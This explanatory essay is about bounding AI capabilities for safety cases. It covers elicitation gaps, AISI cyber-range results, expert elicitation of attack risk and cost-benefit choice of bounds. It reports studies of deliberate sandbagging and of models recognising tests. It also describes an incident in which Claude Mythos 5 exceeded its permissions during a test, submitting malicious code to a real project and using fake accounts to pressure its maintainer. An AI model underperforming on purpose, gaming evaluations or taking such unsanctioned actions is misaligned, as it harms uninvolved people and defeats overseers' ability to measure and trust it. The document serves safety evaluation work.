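Researchers have known about the first problem for years. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and extra training on particular tasks. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

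In early 2024, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their models solved 29 per cent of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level. By the end of the year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reported a score of 95 per cent, using ordinary prompting, standard tools and several attempts at each exercise. Newer models explain part of the difference, but the methods were simple enough for any tester to have tried.

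Testers can also get outsiders to do the elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to teams that used AI agents, with a total of $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams placed in the top 5 per cent of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10 per cent of about 8,000 in the other. The prizes cost little compared with an evaluator's salary, and the outside teams have no stake in a low score. A developer can hardly do this with a secret model, so the method suits models that are already public.

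Computing budgets matter just as much for long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the institute's results on one range, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The researchers varied the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Results rose by a roughly constant amount each time the researchers multiplied the budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

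The model was the same in both cases, so any claim about what Opus 4.6 can do needs to state the budget. AISI found that Opus 4.6's successor, Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps. At the rate just described, switching to the new model added about as many steps as giving the old one a tenfold larger budget. A test of a new model on a small budget may therefore measure what an attacker with a larger budget could have done with the previous model.

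Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to correct because the model causes the error. Early experiments showed that it was possible. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. The researchers had not told the model to do badly, but they had given it a reason to, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often models would underperform deliberately in ordinary tests.

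In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, from the same year, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones well. Examining the models' internals was more promising but could mislead. Training on a single correct example of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been underperforming, so a higher score didn't prove that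 a model had been.

That is a serious flaw for someone trying to catch a dishonest model. It matters much less to someone setting a capability bound, who wants the highest score the model can reach and doesn't need to know why the earlier score was lower. An analyst can therefore get a useful bound without deciding whether the model is honest. However, testers may have no correct example to offer for tasks beyond human experts. The red team also trained its models to underperform, so a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently.

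Testers can also read what a model writes while it works. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything in its methods would make the results misleading. Such questions are necessary because a model that learns during training that graders read its reasoning may learn to write what they like. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure to a considerable extent.

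To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities might therefore go undetected.

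Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's capability score, and recognition matters more in tests of behaviour. The largest documented errors in capability tests came from weak methods and small budgets, which are also the easiest problems to fix. Testers who blame a low score on deception before trying better tools are probably wrong about the cause, though that could change quickly as models get better at recognising tests.

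### Setting a safety margin

A margin has to cover how far the test fell short of the model's real ability, and how much that ability could grow before the next test. If $e$ is the factor by which better elicitation might raise the measured capability, $t$ is the time until the next test and $d$ is the time in which capability doubles, the margin $m$ should satisfy

$$m \geq e \times 2^{t/d}.$$

Growth rates are better measured. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

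Suppose a developer tests every six months and allows a factor of 2 for better elicitation. The longest tasks its model can handle must then be at least 3.4 times shorter than the dangerous ones under the November estimate, and 4.8 times shorter under the February estimate. A margin chosen in November would have been too small three months later, before any model had done anything surprising. Newer models then exceeded the February projection. The starting level was probably too low as well, because AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit in its longest cyber-range tests.

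Developers first set their published margins by convention. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue while the tests ran. It said at the time that choosing the buffer properly would require measuring how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

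The sixfold buffer left little room for error, because a developer that had used up the fourfold interval between tests had only a factor of 1.5 remaining. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied were worth a factor of more than five. Testers could include the techniques they knew about, but one good new technique discovered in the months after a test could have exceeded the remaining margin several times over.

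The size of a margin also depends on what is measured. Mowshowitz compares two of Anthropic's results for Model 2. On a general index of capability, it was 1.5 points ahead of the company's previous best, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. The margin on the general index therefore doesn't reflect most of the progress in the ability that the research threshold is about. It is safer to measure the margin on the ability named in the inability argument, even if the general index is more precise.

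An early warning threshold also provides a margin, because the developer sets it below the level it considers dangerous. It is useful only if people can tell when a model has reached it. When Anthropic and METR can't agree whether the July models had crossed the threshold, an unknown amount of the margin is already gone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But all 12 developers it assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Bridge engineers can calculate the margin they need because they are told how often a bridge may fail. An AI developer that hasn't chosen an acceptable exceedance rate can't show that its margin is large enough.

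Analysts who evaluate safeguards add a safety margin by giving the red team abilities that match or exceed those measured in the model.

### Cyber tests from April to December 2026

AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly a capability bound can fail. At the start of April 2026, no known model had completed a simulated attack on The Last Ones from start to finish. The table gives the results that followed.

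| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's hardest company network | none |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's hardest company network | every completed run |

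AISI published the first of these results in April. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the next three. The last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which AISI published on 1 December. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

With only ten runs, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. However, the same version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and this suggests that it really had improved. Small samples weaken claims of inability even more, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent.

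The sudden change is partly arithmetic. Suppose for simplicity that an attack has 32 steps and that each succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each step completes the whole attack 3 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, that rises to 52 per cent. A tester who counts only complete attacks therefore sees scores near zero for a long time, followed by a sharp rise. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning. Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average when the best score for complete attacks was still zero.

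The results can also overstate what a model could do against a real company. AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, all of which a well-run company would have. In the December tests, safeguards were off and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in, and both models did original security research to break it. The results don't show that these models could break into any company they chose, but they leave a developer without the evidence it would need to argue that the models couldn't.

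Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on different tests. On its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, the success rates were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Analysts could still base an inability argument on the Elite challenges. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. The label "Elite" is therefore not a good reason to assume that models will keep failing those challenges for long.

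Cost is no longer much of a limit either. At $168 a run, RAND's lowest grade of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five. That amateur couldn't get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so protection now comes from the safeguards and from control of the weights. AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI had stopped ruling out that level months earlier, so its safety argument didn't depend on the models testing below it in December.

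### What a model can do and what it tends to do

One successful run is enough to show that a model can do something. To know what it tends to do, analysts need to measure how often it does it, and that rate depends on the circumstances. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish capability from tendency.

AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts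 to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The nine runs are enough to show that Mythos 5 has the capability, and the other 34 don't weaken that evidence. Across all 43 runs the rate was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent, which estimates this model's tendency on this exercise with these permissions. That rate is no reason to expect Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software in a fifth of its ordinary tasks, and nobody could have calculated it from the model's scores on hacking tests.

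When AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. So a model's answers to questions about right and wrong can be poor evidence of what it will do during a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the three the company had reported earlier partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

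Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the attack rate fell. The newer models should also behave better in real use if better training caused the drop, but they might not if they only recognised the test.

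An earlier experiment makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions against its instructions, after which the rate in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the paper also reports that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so recognising the tests probably accounted for some of the improvement. Both explanations may be partly true of the Claude models, and the replays alone can't show how much each contributes.

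Newer models can behave worse than older ones. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

If a newer Claude model can do what Mythos 5 did, an analyst who treats it as untrusted assumes that it will. This capability bound applies whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at recognising tests, which is disputed. It also covers models with no hostile aims. Mythos 5 appears to have been trying to finish its exercise, but the maintainer of the software project needed the same protection as he would have if the model had meant him harm.

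## Expert estimates of what attackers could do

Analysts often have to set a capability bound that they can't test directly. They can't test a model that a company will build in 2028, and no responsible laboratory would let volunteers attempt a complete biological attack. Counting past cases doesn't help when there are hardly any. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, which leaves nothing to check an estimate against.

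In such cases, analysts ask experts. A careful procedure can reveal what they already believe, how sure they are and where they disagree, but their answers contain no new observations.

### Asking a group of experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked how AI would change the risk that a criminal group of RAND's OC3 grade breaks into a small company and holds its data to ransom. Their procedure had six steps:

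1. Analysts split the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry or moving between machines. They left out any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack.
2. They estimated each stage without AI from incident reports and case studies, which gave the experts a starting figure.
3. Each expert, working alone, gave a best guess for each stage, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They also wrote down their reasons.
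4. The experts met online to discuss their differences, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion.
5. Each expert revised their estimates alone, so nobody had to back down in front of the group.
6. Analysts combined the revised answers.

This takes a lot of expert time. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities for the ransomware attack at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise those 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

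The nine experts had equal weight. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one stage is probably pessimistic about the others. If the computer had mixed different experts' values in one run, their differences would have partly cancelled out and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

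Some analysts instead weight experts by how well they answer test questions to which the analyst, but not the experts, knows the answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed this method. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer as often as the experts said they would. The method works only if the test questions resemble the real ones, and such questions are hard to write for an attack that has never happened.

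Equal weighting also has a drawback. One of the nine experts seems to have overlooked the starting figure without AI and gave an estimate only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Each still supplied a ninth of the final result.

### Multiplying the stages

If an attack fails whenever any stage fails, its chance of success is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

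where each $p_i$ is the chance of passing stage $i$ for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones.

Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 0.3 chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack succeeds with probability $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, or about once in 410 attempts. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 0.45, the total becomes $0.45^5 = 0.0185$, or about once in 54 attempts. Making each stage 1.5 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attack $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, times as likely to succeed.

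A model that helps a little at every stage can therefore be more dangerous than one that solves a single stage. Raising the chance of success at one stage from 0.3 to 1 would multiply the overall chance by only 3.3. Errors also multiply across stages, so experts who guess 0.45 at every stage when the truth is 0.3 will overestimate the overall chance by a factor of 7.6.

The wording of the question can matter even more. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers are skilled enough to pass all five stages and the rest would fail at every one. An expert who considers each stage separately could correctly answer 30 per cent five times. Multiplying those answers gives 0.24 per cent, although 30 per cent of attackers would succeed. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of passing each stage given success at the previous one.

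Multiplication also misleads when a stage has alternative routes. If an intruder has a 0.3 chance of getting in through a fraudulent email and an independent 0.3 chance through a software flaw, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 0.51. Anterola and colleagues point out that, for biological attacks, an analyst who considers only one route at a stage will set the bound too low.

### Models of cyber risk

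Analysts first tried this approach on a single stage of an attack. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated the chance that cybercriminals attacking a large corporation would succeed at that stage, assuming the criminals had full use of an AI model.

By December 2025 Murray and colleagues had built nine complete models. Each covers a level of attacker, a type of target and a method, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state's top-priority espionage. The expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate AI's effect on each factor, experts looked at a task from a hacking benchmark and assumed that attackers had an AI model able to solve that task and all the easier ones in the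 benchmark.

Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine risk models, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Claude also made estimates for the ransomware model, and its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk. The other eight models may therefore show less risk than human experts would have estimated.

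AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing. It lowered the estimated risk for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude attributed the decrease to AI tools hindering skilled attackers, but part of it came from the method. The starting estimates without AI allowed for a small chance of enormous damage, which raised their average. Claude often gave narrower ranges that excluded this possibility, so the average fell even where AI made little difference.

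The models show no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. An analyst therefore has no basis for adjusting every level of RAND's attacker scale by the same factor. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

The estimates also became outdated quickly. The best model in October 2025 solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93 per cent and rejected Cybench as too easy to be informative.

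### A common threshold for AI developers

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum standard that outsiders could use to check any developer. OpenAI's threshold for cyber risk describes what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm that would result, and Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues converted capability into expected yearly harm. The table shows the sources of their main inputs.

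| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model completes a simulated attack | 60% for Claude Mythos Preview | Measured, in ten runs |
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Outside estimate, from surveys of victims and security spending |
| How that harm divides among ten kinds of attack | Adjusted to add up to the total | Assumed |
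| How many more attacks AI causes, and how many more succeed | Varies by attacker | Mostly assumed |
| How far restrictions on access reduce the harm | Varies by type of release | Assumed |
| How much AI helps defenders | Zero | Assumed |

With these inputs, letting the public use a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About three quarters of this would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware. AI may also help defenders most against these attacks. If better defences prevented 75 per cent of the added harm from them, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

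Anterola and colleagues compare the result with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. They find that public access would add about $13.6 billion in harm even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. For the added harm to fall below $1 billion, their assumptions about AI would also have to be about 14 times too high. An error that large is possible because nobody has measured the inputs. The comparison is also uneven, as they acknowledge, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident and their total consists mostly of many small crimes.

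Under the proposed threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack from start to finish within a fixed computing budget. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so one lucky run can still meet the threshold. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent would fix this, since the model would then need two successes in ten runs.

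Anterola and colleagues found that they couldn't yet set a usable threshold for biological weapons. No single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for models to improve and is widely accepted. Experts could estimate each stage, but nobody could check their estimates against real attacks.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from lone attackers and very small groups. He multiplied the number of people with a given education by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to 1.0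 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of capable graduates who would try to make the virus doubles, from about 3 to 6 in 100 million. No capability test can measure that share. An analyst who only wants to bound capability can leave the share out and use the estimate of how many people could make the virus, which a trial could check.

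### How forecasts have turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published the largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

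In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than predicted.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk was already about 1.5 per cent. But an expert who learned that the condition had come true much sooner than expected might conclude either that AI had become dangerous early or that the test was a poor measure of danger.

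Other forecasts of AI's abilities have had mixed results. The table adds figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions.

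| What people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches top virologists on the test | after 2030 | by April 2025 |
| When AI scores 33% on a hard programming benchmark | end of 2030 | soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on Cybench in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark in 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Best score on a software repair benchmark in 2025 | 88% | 81% |
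| Novices with AI who complete three core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5% |

Forecasters often expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but in the last row, which covers the 2025 trial with 153 novices, they expected AI to help people far more than it did. An analyst therefore can't correct expert estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction. Someone who predicts a future test score and then guesses what it means for real attackers could make both errors, which would cancel out only by luck.

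Knowing the subject didn't guarantee a better forecast. Virologists predicted that 40 per cent of the novices with AI would succeed, while superforecasters predicted 16 per cent. But superforecasters did worse than subject experts at predicting AI progress in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent.

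The tournament does support combining answers. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But it was no more accurate than simply extrapolating existing trends, so analysts who ask experts about future test scores should at least show them the trend first.

Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again three months later, after telling them the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters estimated what share of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and the middle half of their estimates fell between 6 and 7.5 per cent. In a group of 77 novices, one extra success would change the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so that range spans about one participant. The forecasters' agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because they had all just seen the results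 of the same small trial.

### From ordinary questions to extreme ones

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the events they rate as 30 per cent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "High" in 2025. OpenAI did so, but one such event is weak evidence of bad forecasting. The outcome depended on OpenAI's decision as well as on what its models could do, since the company applied the rating to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

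Good calibration on ordinary questions is good reason to take a person's "70 per cent" seriously on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from a 1.5 per cent risk. Even 100 years of records would not be enough to be confident which estimate was right. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of a century without such an epidemic would be 74 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher one.

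Researchers have checked whether people who forecast near-term events well agree about extreme risks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Before seeing the results, those people put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the whole group, where a quarter of forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more.

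Small changes in the question can also make estimates of extreme outcomes hard to compare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. By comparison, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent would add up to less than 2 per cent over the same period. But the survey counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Ordinary cybercrime does that much damage every ten weeks, according to the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use.

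## Choosing a bound when the evidence leaves a range

Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters whose estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak differed by a factor of 200 or more. A health agency has to decide what to prepare for without waiting for them to agree.

The usual economic answer is to choose the bound with the lowest total of two costs, the cost of the defence and the expected loss from attacks that exceed it:

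$$K(c) + p(c)\,L$$

Here $c$ is the capability bound, $K(c)$ is the yearly cost of defending against attackers up to that level, $p(c)$ is the yearly chance of an attack beyond it, and $L$ is the loss from such an attack. The table compares three invented bounds, with costs and losses in millions of dollars.

| Bound | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an attack beyond it | Total if the loss is 500 | Total if the loss is 10,000 |
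|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 2% | 11 | 201 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.5% | **5.5** | 53 |
| Strict | 10 | 0.3% | 11.5 | **40** |

Moving from the middle bound to the strict one costs 7 more a year. This reduces the expected loss by only 1 if the loss is 500, but by 20 if it is 10,000. The middle bound is the cheapest overall for any loss between about 133 and 3,500, so a rough estimate of the loss is often enough to choose a bound.

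When the probability is itself uncertain, a planner who uses only the most likely figure can set the bound too low. Suppose the planner is 90 per cent sure of the 0.5 per cent figure for the middle bound, but sees a 10 per cent chance that attackers have improved and the true figure is 20 per cent. The average is then 2.45 per cent. With a loss of 500, the middle bound's total rises to 15.25, and the strict bound has the lower total if its own figure still holds.

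A planner who can't say whether the loss would be 500 or 10,000 can instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the bound with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice. The strict bound is at most 6 worse than the best choice, the middle bound at most 13 worse and the lenient bound at most 161 worse, so the rule favours the strict bound here.

### Unknown probabilities and permanent losses

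For some attacks, nobody has a usable probability to put into the formula. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, cite two estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller put the chance that a terrorist group will acquire a nuclear weapon at far below one in a million. Graham Allison put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on US soil within ten years at 50 per cent. These are different events, but if both figures were ten-year chances of an attack costing $5 trillion, the expected loss would be under $500,000 a year by Mueller's figure and $250 billion a year by Allison's. The formula could therefore justify almost any budget.

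In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke defends thinking that emphasises consequences over probabilities. Clarke's article *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008) argues that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution from which to estimate probabilities. In an interview about *Worst Cases*, Clarke says that thinking about what is possible should balance thinking about what is likely. Airline passengers know that crashes are extremely rare, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet, and it is reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences.

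Clarke also points out that nobody calls people irrational for buying life insurance when they will probably not die soon. This is a good argument for paying something to guard against unlikely disasters, but insurers still set their prices by probability. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property in 2009 was $9,541 a year. Few owners would buy the same cover at a hundred times that price. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the insurer must have put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000 a year.

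Permanent losses are a stronger reason to plan for the worst. Choosing the middle bound over the strict one saves 7 a year, and over a long period these savings may cover the losses from the extra attacks, but only if the defender survives the first one. Savings cannot bring back people killed in a pandemic or recall model weights that a thief has posted online.

Analysts can allow for this by using a very large loss, but an infinite loss gives every bound an infinite total, so the formula can't be used to choose between them. A better method is to decide how often a permanent loss is tolerable, then choose the least burdensome bound that meets that limit. De Gelder and Op den Camp did something similar when they fixed how often traffic could exceed their braking limit before calculating the limit. In the example, a ceiling of 0.4 per cent a year would require the strict bound whatever the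 size of the loss.

### What worst-case planning costs

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst outcome and treating it as certain. He argues that this covers only half of a cost-benefit calculation and puts an impossible burden of proof on anyone who proposes an action, because they must show that the worst can't happen. He adds that worst-case thinking can support opposite conclusions, since a new nuclear plant might melt down, but a country without the plant might run out of power. He also thinks it rewards ignorance by replacing what people know with what they can imagine.

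Clarke replies that possibilistic thinking doesn't ignore likelihood, and the 2008 article proposes tools to make it more disciplined. This answers the objection that it treats the worst case as certain. But when each option has its own worst case, such as a meltdown or a power shortage, the person choosing still has to ask which is more likely.

Mueller and Stewart tried to measure the cost of planning for the worst. After the attacks of September 2001, US governments increased their yearly spending on homeland security by about $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart generously assumed that this extra spending reduced the risk by 45 percentage points, on top of a 50-point reduction from older measures and a more alert public. The number of attacks that would have to occur each year without the extra spending, for it to pay for itself, is

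$$\frac{\$75\ \text{billion}}{\text{loss per attack} \times 0.45}.$$

| Kind of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| The London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| The attacks of September 2001 | $200 billion | about 1 a year |
| A nuclear explosion in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years |

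Mueller and Stewart blame part of the overspending on inflated estimates of what terrorists could do. After September 2001, US intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives were in the country, but by 2005 the FBI had not found a single true sleeper cell. The Department of Homeland Security also combined its numbers badly. It often scored a target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the scores, so a target that nobody would attack could still get 80 points out of 100. Overprotection can also kill people. One study that Mueller and Stewart cite estimated that airport security delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year because some travellers drove instead of flying.

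One objection is that the spending may have kept attacks rare. Mueller and Stewart reply that, by the usual standards for unacceptable risk, the measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year to be justified. The plots that authorities exposed would have killed far fewer people even if all had succeeded.

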